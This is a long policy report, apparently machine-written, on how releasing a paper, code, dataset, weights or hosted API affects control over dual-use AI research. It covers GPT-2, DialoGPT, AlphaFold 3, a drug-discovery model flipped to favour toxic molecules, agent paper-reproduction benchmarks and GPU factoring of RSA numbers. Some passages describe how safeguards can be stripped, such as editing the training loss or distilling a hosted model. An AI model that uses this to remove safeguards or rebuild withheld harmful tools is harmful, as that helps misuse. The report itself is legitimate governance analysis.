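# Paper, code, data, weights or API: how the form of a machine-learning release affects control over dual-use research

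## What a machine-learning release contains and what its form decides

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers can share a machine-learning project by publishing a paper that describes the method, posting the code, sharing the training dataset, putting the trained model online as a file, or keeping the model on their own machines and letting other people send it requests. Many projects combine several of these. The parts that a team makes available form the project's release surface. The choice matters most for dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes, because it affects whether the team can later cut off access. A team can quickly shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't make readers forget a published paper.

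### From data to a working model

To build a model, developers gather text, images or other records, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and convert the rest into a form a program can read. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of simple calculating units and the connections between them, and write training code. During training, the model makes a prediction on each example, and the code adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the errors. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together with the architecture they make up a working trained model.

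For a leading general-purpose model, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning costs much less, and developers use it to make a model good at a particular job and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

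To use the finished weights, someone has to load them onto chips with inference code, the software that feeds in a request and computes the answer. A public chatbot has further layers. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, which consists of datasets, code and weights, from the system around it. The system adds the chips and drivers the model runs on, as well as an interface, usage logs and often an external filter that blocks harmful content. A release of the weights alone leaves out that filter.

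Each form of release gives recipients a different part of the work. A paper explains the idea and, if it is detailed, how to implement it. A code repository may contain the whole training pipeline or only the inference code, which is all the code that Meta supplied with its Llama models. A dataset provides the raw material for training. A weight file provides the trained model, so recipients don't have to pay for the computing used to train it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, whether or not its code and training data are public.

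Hosted access transfers none of these parts. The model stays on the provider's machines, and people use it through a web page or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. But users can sometimes extract information about one part of a model through their access to another, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. A rival can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

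### Dual use in biology and computer security

Research into how to make a novel virus is a standard biological example of dual-use research. It may help vaccine developers, and it may also help someone start an outbreak. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that these effects need not balance, because publication gives defenders little to work with if a virus resists vaccination. General-purpose AI models have brought this problem into machine learning. They can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and they may also speed up the search for treatments. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, whether inside the model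 (a trained refusal) or around it (filters, monitoring, bans).

The cyber example comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress. In an October 2026 test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the developer Z.ai, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Programmers need to see a fix to check it, but the same code shows attackers where the hole is. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued that disclosure often favours the defence in software, since a patch closes the hole completely and spreads automatically. The Firefox result suggests that attackers can now cheaply exploit the interval before the patch reaches users.

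### Five properties of a release

Copyability is how easily a recipient can make a full copy and pass it on. Reuse friction is the money, skill and time a recipient needs, and the missing parts they must supply, to put a release to working use. Visibility of use is how much the releaser can learn about what recipients do with the release. Revocation means stopping people who already have access from using what the team released. Taking down a download page is not revocation, because it stops only newcomers. Contractual control is the releaser's power to set conditions and enforce them.

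*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists similar properties for open-weight models alone: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no reliable way to monitor use. The table extends the comparison to the other forms of release. Its grades are judgements about the usual case.

| Surface | Copyability | Reuse friction | Visibility of use | Revocation | Contractual control |
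|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | High: text costs nothing to copy | High: readers must rebuild everything else | Very low: reading leaves little trace | None: readers keep what they learned | Very weak: copyright covers the wording, not the idea |
| Code | High: one command duplicates a repository | Medium: it runs, but data, weights or chips may be missing | Low: download counts do not reveal purposes | Very weak: deleting the page leaves the copies | Weak to moderate: a licence sets terms, but breaches are hard to see |
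| Dataset | High, though size can slow it | Medium to high: the user still has to train a model | Low: training happens on the user's machines | Very weak: copies remain, and so do models trained on them | Moderate: an agreement can bind named recipients |
| Weights | High: the model is a file | Low to medium: training is complete, but running it takes hardware | Low: the developer does not see local use | Very weak: existing copies go on working | Weak to moderate: licences exist, but enforcement is hard |
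| Hosted access | Low: users can copy answers, not the model | Lowest: the provider supplies the hardware | High: every request passes through the provider | Strong: the provider can close an account or the service | Strong: the provider can cut off anyone who breaks the terms |

The entries for weights need the most qualification, because running a model as a working service takes more than having the file. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, cost at least $200,000 in early 2025, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Renting chips is often more accessible than buying them, and a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 model ran on a personal computer. Reuse friction for weights therefore ranges from almost nothing to a sum that most individuals could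 not afford.

How much a developer can learn about the use of its open weights also depends on where they run. A dedicated hosting company knows which model it is serving, and Kapoor and colleagues think developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. When people run the weights on a private machine, there is no such intermediary. The developer also can't fix the model for every user at once, as a provider can with a hosted model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

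### The gradient from closed to fully open

A common way to order these options is by degree of openness. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher was one.
2. Staged release: the developer widens access step by step, with a decision at each step.
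3. Hosted access through an app or web page, which allows little beyond entering a request and reading the result.
4. API access, which lets outside programs query the model while the provider tracks users and limits their rate of use. It gives researchers more to work with: outsiders used the API to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.
5. Downloadable weights, with other components, such as the training data, held back.
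6. Fully open: every component is public, as when the research collective EleutherAI released its GPT-J model and the Pile, a large text dataset.

More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. Control falls unevenly, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical break at the point where the public can download the weights. The developer can update filters, watch usage patterns, revoke access or shut the system down only before that point.

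A single scale of openness also combines things that vary separately. Staging concerns timing, and a team can stage any of the other options. Licence terms also vary independently. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model built by the BigScience research community, as fully open, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a seven-level version of the scale and puts BLOOM one level below the most open, because its licence restricts use. Kembery and colleagues object that describing openness as a spectrum implies that what people can do with a model grows in step with its openness. They would have developers specify which part of the model they are sharing, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. This is clumsier than a single scale but fits dual-use decisions better, because a laboratory can publish a sensitive dataset and withhold its weights, or do the reverse,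 and a single level can't describe the different risks of those two choices.

### Which part helps whom

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but would not have discovered it alone.

Each component of a release mainly helps a different group of people. A strong scientific insight helps highly skilled people who had fallen just short of finding it. Code does more for less skilled people, because an expert who has the paper could write the code unaided. Weights help people who cannot pay for training, so releasing them matters more when training took more computing. This applies to defenders as well as attackers.

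Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how many people fall into any of these zones. Their reasoning also applies to the remaining surfaces. A dataset helps people who know how to train a model but could not have collected the examples, which may have taken a laboratory years to produce. Hosted access helps people with neither hardware nor technical training, and Solaiman and colleagues note that an easy interface opens a model to everyone, including malicious users with little computer literacy. The zones overlap in practice, since someone who downloads weights saves the cost of training and also benefits from engineering skill they may lack.

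### Reuse cost and time gained

Two rough sums make these comparisons easier to carry out. They are this report's own bookkeeping, not an established model.

*Reuse cost* = rebuilding the missing parts + adapting the result + running it

*Time gained by withholding a part* = the time until the first of these: independent rebuilding, a leak, a rival's release

Suppose a team has built a model that finds flaws in software. The figures here are invented. Collecting the data cost $200,000, writing the code $100,000 and training the model $2 million. An outsider would spend $20,000 adapting the model and $30,000 running it. If the team publishes only a paper, the outsider's reuse cost is $2.35 million. Adding the code lowers it to $2.25 million, and adding the dataset as well lowers it to $2.05 million. If the team releases the weights with working inference code, the cost falls to $50,000.

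If the data and training costs were swapped, so that the data cost $2 million and the training run $200,000, the paper alone would still leave a reuse cost of $2.35 million, but the paper, code and dataset together would reduce it to $250,000. A team that withheld its weights but published its dataset would then lose most of the protection that the cost of reuse provides.

If an independent team would need 18 months to rebuild the weights, a leak would come after 30 months, and a rival will release something equivalent in eight months, then withholding the weights gains eight months, because the rival's release comes first. Better security against leaks would not extend that time, though poor security could greatly shorten it.

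Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and other exploratory work, which a competitor who learns what worked can partly avoid. A paper can therefore lower the cost of reuse even without code or weights, though the estimate covers only one company in one year. Rebuilding a model also gets cheaper with time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, and in January 2026 he beat its score on a composite benchmark for about $73.

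Leaks can come quickly. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. Rivals can also catch up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and in October that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. These are gaps in benchmark scores, so they are only a loose guide to when an equivalent of a particular withheld model will appear. How much harm the delay prevents depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, publications and tools already make possible.

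Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, rather than publish because someone else soon will and withholding would gain only a short delay. The second sum partly supports their view, because other researchers choose when to release their own work. If they all held back, the eight-month delay in the example would lengthen until either the independent rebuilding or the leak ended it.

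## The paper: what a written description lets others rebuild

A machine-learning paper gives its readers an idea and evidence that the idea works. A detailed paper also gives the size of the model, the make-up of the training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each correction. The evidence alone is useful, because a team that knows a goal is reachable can justify spending more to reach it. Some papers also report failed experiments, which the team can then avoid repeating.

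Papers also leave a lot out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) call a paper a lossy compression of the research behind it, so readers can't recover every detail. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know how much computing it would take to reproduce each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, but they could take the figure directly from only 20 of the papers.

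Authors have almost no control over how a paper is used except in choosing what to leave out, because once it is published they cannot recall it or monitor its use. Readers keep their copies even after a retraction, and someone planning harm has no reason to publish work that cites the paper.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe built their 2020 framework to judge whether publishing research increases or reduces its misuse. On the attackers' side, they consider counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. They also consider whether attackers can apply the knowledge. An attacker has to notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever is missing, which may be nothing or a large investment. Even defensive research can help attackers, since the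 design of a detection system is useful to someone trying to evade it.

Defenders also gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it, but they need a workable fix, people to develop it, and a cheap way to spread it too. Software usually meets these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast it with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The researcher who found it knew of no simple, fully effective countermeasure except abandoning master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

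Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI misuses resemble the lock problem more than the software problem. AI can imitate human speech and writing, so its misuse often exploits a social habit, such as recognising people by their voices. In one case criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The habit is useful, and nobody can send out an update that replaces it. They tentatively conclude that publication will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This argument too is theoretical, and it leaves out the other benefits of open science.

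Some teams that built language models at the time argued for openness. Researchers at the University of Washington designed Grover, a model that produces fake news, to study the threat, and published the research with code for building the model. Shevlane and Dafoe report that these researchers argued that malicious actors would easily build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to understand the attack, and that secrecy was a poor form of security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, whose team published the language model CTRL, at first criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, but argued that the danger was a reason for openness because researchers needed access to the tools to expose and guard against malicious uses.

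The two sides disagree mainly about whether studying an attack produces a defence that works. For machine-written text, the obvious defence is a detector. Grover's developers found that the Grover articles that got past their detection system were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a deployed detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s.

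A few percentage points of accuracy can greatly change how many of a detector's flags are wrong. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones.

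Shevlane and Dafoe add that large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and would probably discover the relevant insight without help. This weakens the argument that publishing helps defenders when the defender is such a platform, but not when it is a small newspaper or a school, which has no such research team.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

Most of this argument grew out of the release of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it along with the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called the plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million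 in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Between releases, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the unreleased full model so that they could study persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection. One of them, Cornell, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Judging by the same scores, the August release of the 774-million version had probably already made most of the measured persuasive power public.

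By August, more than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. A team at Brown University then released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling led the work. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied the computing. On most of the datasets the team tried, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

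The students used other public releases as well as the paper, which gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned the training data. OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions. The students adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. They modified a public program to collect web pages, and turned text into numbers with the encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. Much of what OpenAI withheld was therefore available in other people's releases or in its own earlier ones.

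By the calculation in the previous section, the independent rebuilding ended the delay. The Brown weights appeared between the August and November releases, so withholding the full model kept it from the general public for at least six months and less than nine. The delay was shorter for groups that had privately replicated it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that several months was too long, given that researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing software flaws. That comparison assumes that a fix is on its way, as it usually is in software, but no similar fix was coming for the public's trust in written text.

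In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no tools or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate a language model without its weights.

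The absence of known misuse is weak evidence about whether staging worked, because people were running the smaller models on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't observe them. The model may also have written too poorly to be worth misusing, in which case the delay prevented little. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, as applauding the gradual process but questioning "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and somebody had to create them.

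### The falling cost of an equivalent model

The table shows how GPT-2's training cost fell at each step, using approximate computing costs. The February 2026 figure is based on January's hourly rate and a shorter run.

| Date | Model | Training time and hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips | $43,000 |
| 2019 | Brown University's copy, same size | Google's cloud chips | $50,000 |
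| May 2024 | Smallest GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 90 minutes on 8 Nvidia A100 chips | $20 |
| October 2025 | Slightly better than full GPT-2 | 12 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $288 |
| January 2026 | Slightly better than full GPT-2 | 3.04 hours on 8 H100 chips | $73 |
| February 2026 | Slightly better than full GPT-2 | 2.76 hours on 8 H100 chips | $66 |

The later figures come from projects by Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2024, 2025) recorded as they appeared, and from nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. Karpathy estimates that the total cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The hourly cost dropped from $256 to $24, but most of the saving came from faster chips and better methods, which shortened training.

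These savings do not come from the GPT-2 paper. Karpathy published his training program, about 8,000 lines long, and many of its improvements came from another public project in which contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. By April, AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps, had earned credit for four recent entries in a similar speed contest, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

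The resulting model also matches GPT-2 on a composite test score rather than copying it exactly, but that difference hardly matters to someone who wants the capability. If training costs fell at the same rate for the hypothetical flaw-finding model in the previous section, its $2 million cost would drop to about $128,000 in three years. The rate may be slower for other models, because GPT-2 is small and many people have tried to make it cheaper to train.

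### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxic molecules

GPT-2's developers had published the idea but withheld a working model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues faced a case in which the idea itself was sensitive. Their commentary, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company with a program that proposed new molecules and scored them with predictive models. The program normally rewarded predicted activity against a disease and penalised predicted toxicity.

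A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on new technologies and chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the researchers changed the scoring so that the program rewarded toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic than known ones. The researchers did not make or test any of them, so the results are only predictions, and synthesis remained a separate obstacle.

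They published the general approach, the speed and the outcome, but not the new structures or the code for the altered model. Withholding these denied readers a ready-made list of candidates but did little to protect the method, because similar software was open source and toxicity datasets were public. They observed that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

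In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the commentary was most useful to an attacker who already knew computational chemistry but had not thought of reversing the score. Its value to defenders was the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a warning helps when defenders don't know about a weakness and adds nothing when the misuse is obvious. Urbina and colleagues wrote that they had not considered how someone might misuse their work, which suggests that others in drug discovery hadn't either.

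### How well AI agents work from a paper

A reader with only a paper once needed the skill to implement it. AI agents can now supply some of that skill. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much by giving agents 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents had to write the code from scratch, without seeing the original code. They received clarifications from the papers' authors, so the test was slightly easier than working from the paper alone.

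The researchers worked with one author per paper and listed 8,316 requirements across the set. Some covered whether the code was correct, others whether it ran and whether its results matched the paper's. The researchers ran each submission on a fresh machine and had a language model grade it. The score was the weighted share of requirements met. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with or working towards machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

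Scores have risen since. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 29.45% for GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for their own system. Their system splits the work among several agents that share files, and it costs about $12 a paper. In October, *AgentTime* (2026) reported 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra, though from only four graded runs. The three studies used different grading models and time limits, so they show the upward trend more clearly than the size of the gain.

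An agent that scores 40% may have written much of the code without obtaining any of the main results, so the score is not the share of papers it reproduced. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI, measures partial credit and full reproduction separately in fields outside machine learning, including computational chemistry and biology. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% of the available marks on 93 tasks but fully reproduced only 13. For 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. The tasks were simulations, and each agent received a specification and the specialist software as well as the paper, so missing tools do not explain the low completion rate.

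Training agents specifically to replicate papers also makes them better at it. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a fairly small model, to direct GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. For each task, Faraday had an hour and part of one chip to recreate a figure that the researchers had removed from a paper. On papers from fields it had not trained on, Faraday beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks. An attacker using this setup would still need hosted access to GPT-5.5, where OpenAI could observe the requests.

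### What withholding code still gains

If agents can write the missing code, withholding it should protect less than it did in 2019. Salunkhe and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they sorted their 100 papers by what each paper's authors had released. Agents had to reproduce one central result from each paper within a set tolerance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest success rate on papers without code, at 15%.

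The missing code still made a large difference, but the comparison may overstate it. Authors who don't release code may also write papers that are harder to reproduce, and the agents may have seen some of the released code in training. The study also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Three of its four agents, including the best, were open-weight models, which an attacker could run without a provider monitoring the use.

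Even before agents, people could often reproduce a paper without its code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that did so for 162 of 255 papers. Agents mainly reduce the skill and labour this takes. In Salunkhe and colleagues' own study, the average attempt cost $12.21 across all papers, so ten attempts at one paper would cost about $120. If one in ten succeeded, that would be a low price for a working implementation. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misreads a paper once may misread it again.

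Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73, including some that the agent had judged failures. The most common error was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful runs that had to rebuild a method usually checked a component against a reported figure before devoting computing time to it. The difficulty of this check for an attacker depends on the application. Running a program shows whether it finds a software flaw, but confirming a prediction of toxicity requires a laboratory.

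A much larger trial was also only partly successful. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 conference papers. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. Missing materials and limited-scale tests were among the obstacles.

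Withholding code therefore protects less than it did, though it still stops most attempts by the agents in these studies. It was rarely the main protection for an expensive model. In the previous section's invented example, an agent that wrote the code for free would lower the reuse cost by only about 4%. Salunkhe and colleagues chose experiments needing no more than 96 hours on one H100 chip, about $190 at their prices, so their results are weak evidence about rebuilding a model whose training costs millions. They matter more for small specialised models, such as the one Urbina and colleagues altered, where computing is cheap and much of the data is public.

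### Deciding before publication

After GPT-2, OpenAI joined a project on publication norms run by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to normalize discussion of its consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider in peer review how authors had engaged with the consequences, and to assess papers by risk in a separate process.

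The recommendations are voluntary and deal more with how to make release decisions than with which parts to release. The early review inside an organisation matters most for control, because machine-learning researchers often post a paper online before a conference has reviewed it. Once the paper is online, conference reviewers can't keep it from readers, even if they refuse to endorse it.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers deciding what to publish to compare several versions of a release, from the basic insight alone to a complete tool. A team can also put extra work into defensive tools and publish those, or share some results only with other scientists. They warn that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account.

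The experiments with agents suggest that such a review could also consider the settings and intermediate results a paper reports. These help an agent check whether its reconstruction works, so omitting them could slow misuse even when the main idea is public. Omitting them would also make the paper harder for honest readers to verify.

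## The code: from description to working tool

Published code fills in many of the details that a paper leaves out, because a program won't run until someone has chosen every setting. How much work the code saves depends on which part of the project it covers. A repository may contain code for data processing, training or inference, or agent software, which lets a model use tools.

### What each kind of code saves

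Data-processing code turns raw material into training examples. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes this step for a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit discussions. The researchers split comment threads into separate conversations and discarded those with web links, heavy repetition, offensive language or more than 200 words, which left about 147 million conversations. They also excluded many forums and used a large blocklist of offensive phrases. The paper's description of the dataset lists neither the forums nor the phrases, so anyone recreating the dataset from that description alone would have to guess them.

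Good data can partly replace computing power. TLDR Dev (2026), a newsletter for programmers, summarises a controlled study of open models and datasets from 2019 to 2025, in which better data produced a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency, so the same result would take roughly a twelfth of the computing. Code that recreates a good dataset can therefore lower the cost of training as well as the cost of collecting data.

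Training code saves engineering time. Zhang and colleagues' code sped up training by loading data only when the chips needed it and grouping conversations of similar length. Someone who reuses training code still has to pay for the chips, but gains control over what the model learns. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that anyone who can rerun the training can edit the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors, so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour.

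Inference code is of little practical use without weights, but for someone who has them, it is the last step to a working model. If the architecture is common, a public software library can probably already run the model, so the developer's own code saves little work. The code saves more when the architecture is new, because it shows exactly how the parts fit together.

Agent software passes a model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, then returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. It can take a lot of work to build. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had about 512,000 lines of code in March 2026, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). But a reuser may not need Claude Code, since OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do similar work and were already open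 source, according to a post on DEV Community. Agent software that accepts any model can also become more capable after release, because users can connect it to newer, stronger models.

### DialoGPT and the missing script

In November 2019 Microsoft released DialoGPT's weights and its data-processing and training code, but withheld the script that produced the chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues explained in a footnote that they were "unable to release the generation code at this time" because the model's outputs were occasionally toxic. They instead offered an invitation-only demonstration with toxicity controls.

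The missing script handled the routine task of generating replies. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. A generation script picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Zhang and colleagues had built DialoGPT on GPT-2's architecture and a public library from the company Hugging Face. They also explained in their paper that they picked each word from the ten most likely candidates. A programmer who had already generated text with GPT-2 would have had little left to work out.

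Shevlane uses the case to argue against selective disclosure, which means publishing some parts of a project and withholding others to control its use. Without the script, people could not get any text out of DialoGPT, but with a substitute found online they could get both polite and toxic text. Shevlane claims more generally that there is no "sweet spot" where a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Selective disclosure works better for facts, such as the number of warheads a country has, because one fact can stay secret while others are published. Instructions for making something work usually serve many purposes.

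Leaving a script out of a release screens people by skill and persistence, but a skilled, persistent person may still have bad intentions. Shevlane accepts that people determined enough to find the missing piece may be more responsible on average, but considers this kind of screening an imprecise and insecure way to control use.

The argument is weaker when a piece has only a harmful use. Honest drug designers lost nothing when Urbina and colleagues withheld the code for their toxic-molecule search, though a knowledgeable attacker could recreate it. Withholding an expensive piece doesn't separate good uses from bad, but it can prevent almost everyone from using it for a while, which may be worthwhile if the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

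### AlphaFold 3, May to November 2024

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but released neither the code nor the weights, so scientists could use it only through a web server. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, the server restricted the number and types of predictions and did not let scientists predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs.

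Researchers protested that they couldn't reproduce AlphaFold3's results. DeepMind had at first defended its server as a balance between research access and its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which cites a report in *Nature*. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. After the criticism, DeepMind quickly promised an open version within half a year.

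*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, reports that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to cite biosecurity and ethical concerns as reasons for publishing without the code. DeepMind itself had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access, so the case is poor evidence of what laboratories do when they fear misuse. It still shows how long withheld code stays unavailable and who has to wait for it.

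Other teams built substitutes without waiting for DeepMind to release its code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3, its own model based on the published method, in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Neither model was a copy of DeepMind's, and each developer had to train its own.

On 11 November 2024 DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code for anyone to use non-commercially, but supplied the weights only on request, to scientists with an academic affiliation. Goddard (2024) told fellow users in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that they had to fill in a form and approval took two to three days. The terms limited both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organisations, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

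The code was unavailable for about six months, and the first substitutes appeared after three or four. Much of the delay's effect was on academic scientists who wanted to study drug interactions, because the server blocked those predictions. Isomorphic Labs did not have to wait. The November release didn't end the restriction for rival drug companies, because the terms excluded them. Nobody knows whether the delay slowed anyone who meant harm.

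Microsoft released DialoGPT's weights but withheld a script that was easy to replace. DeepMind ended up doing nearly the opposite, releasing code that other teams had already imitated but keeping control of the weights, which were much harder to replace. Anyone DeepMind turned down would have had to train a model themselves or settle for someone else's.

### AI agents and old public code

Code can also become more useful long after its release, as hardware improves and adapting the code takes less work. In September 2026, two engineers showed this with CADO-NFS, an open-source program that finds the prime factors of large numbers.

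Factoring matters because RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on a public number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can decrypt the messages. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The table compares three of them, using figures from *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020), *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). RSA-250 and RSA-260 are named for their length in decimal digits, and RSA-896 for its length in bits.

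| Number | Length | Date | How CADO-NFS ran | Computing used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | On ordinary processors | 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | On GPUs, with help from the AI agent Devin | 13.5 GPU-years | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | On GPUs, with help from Claude | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

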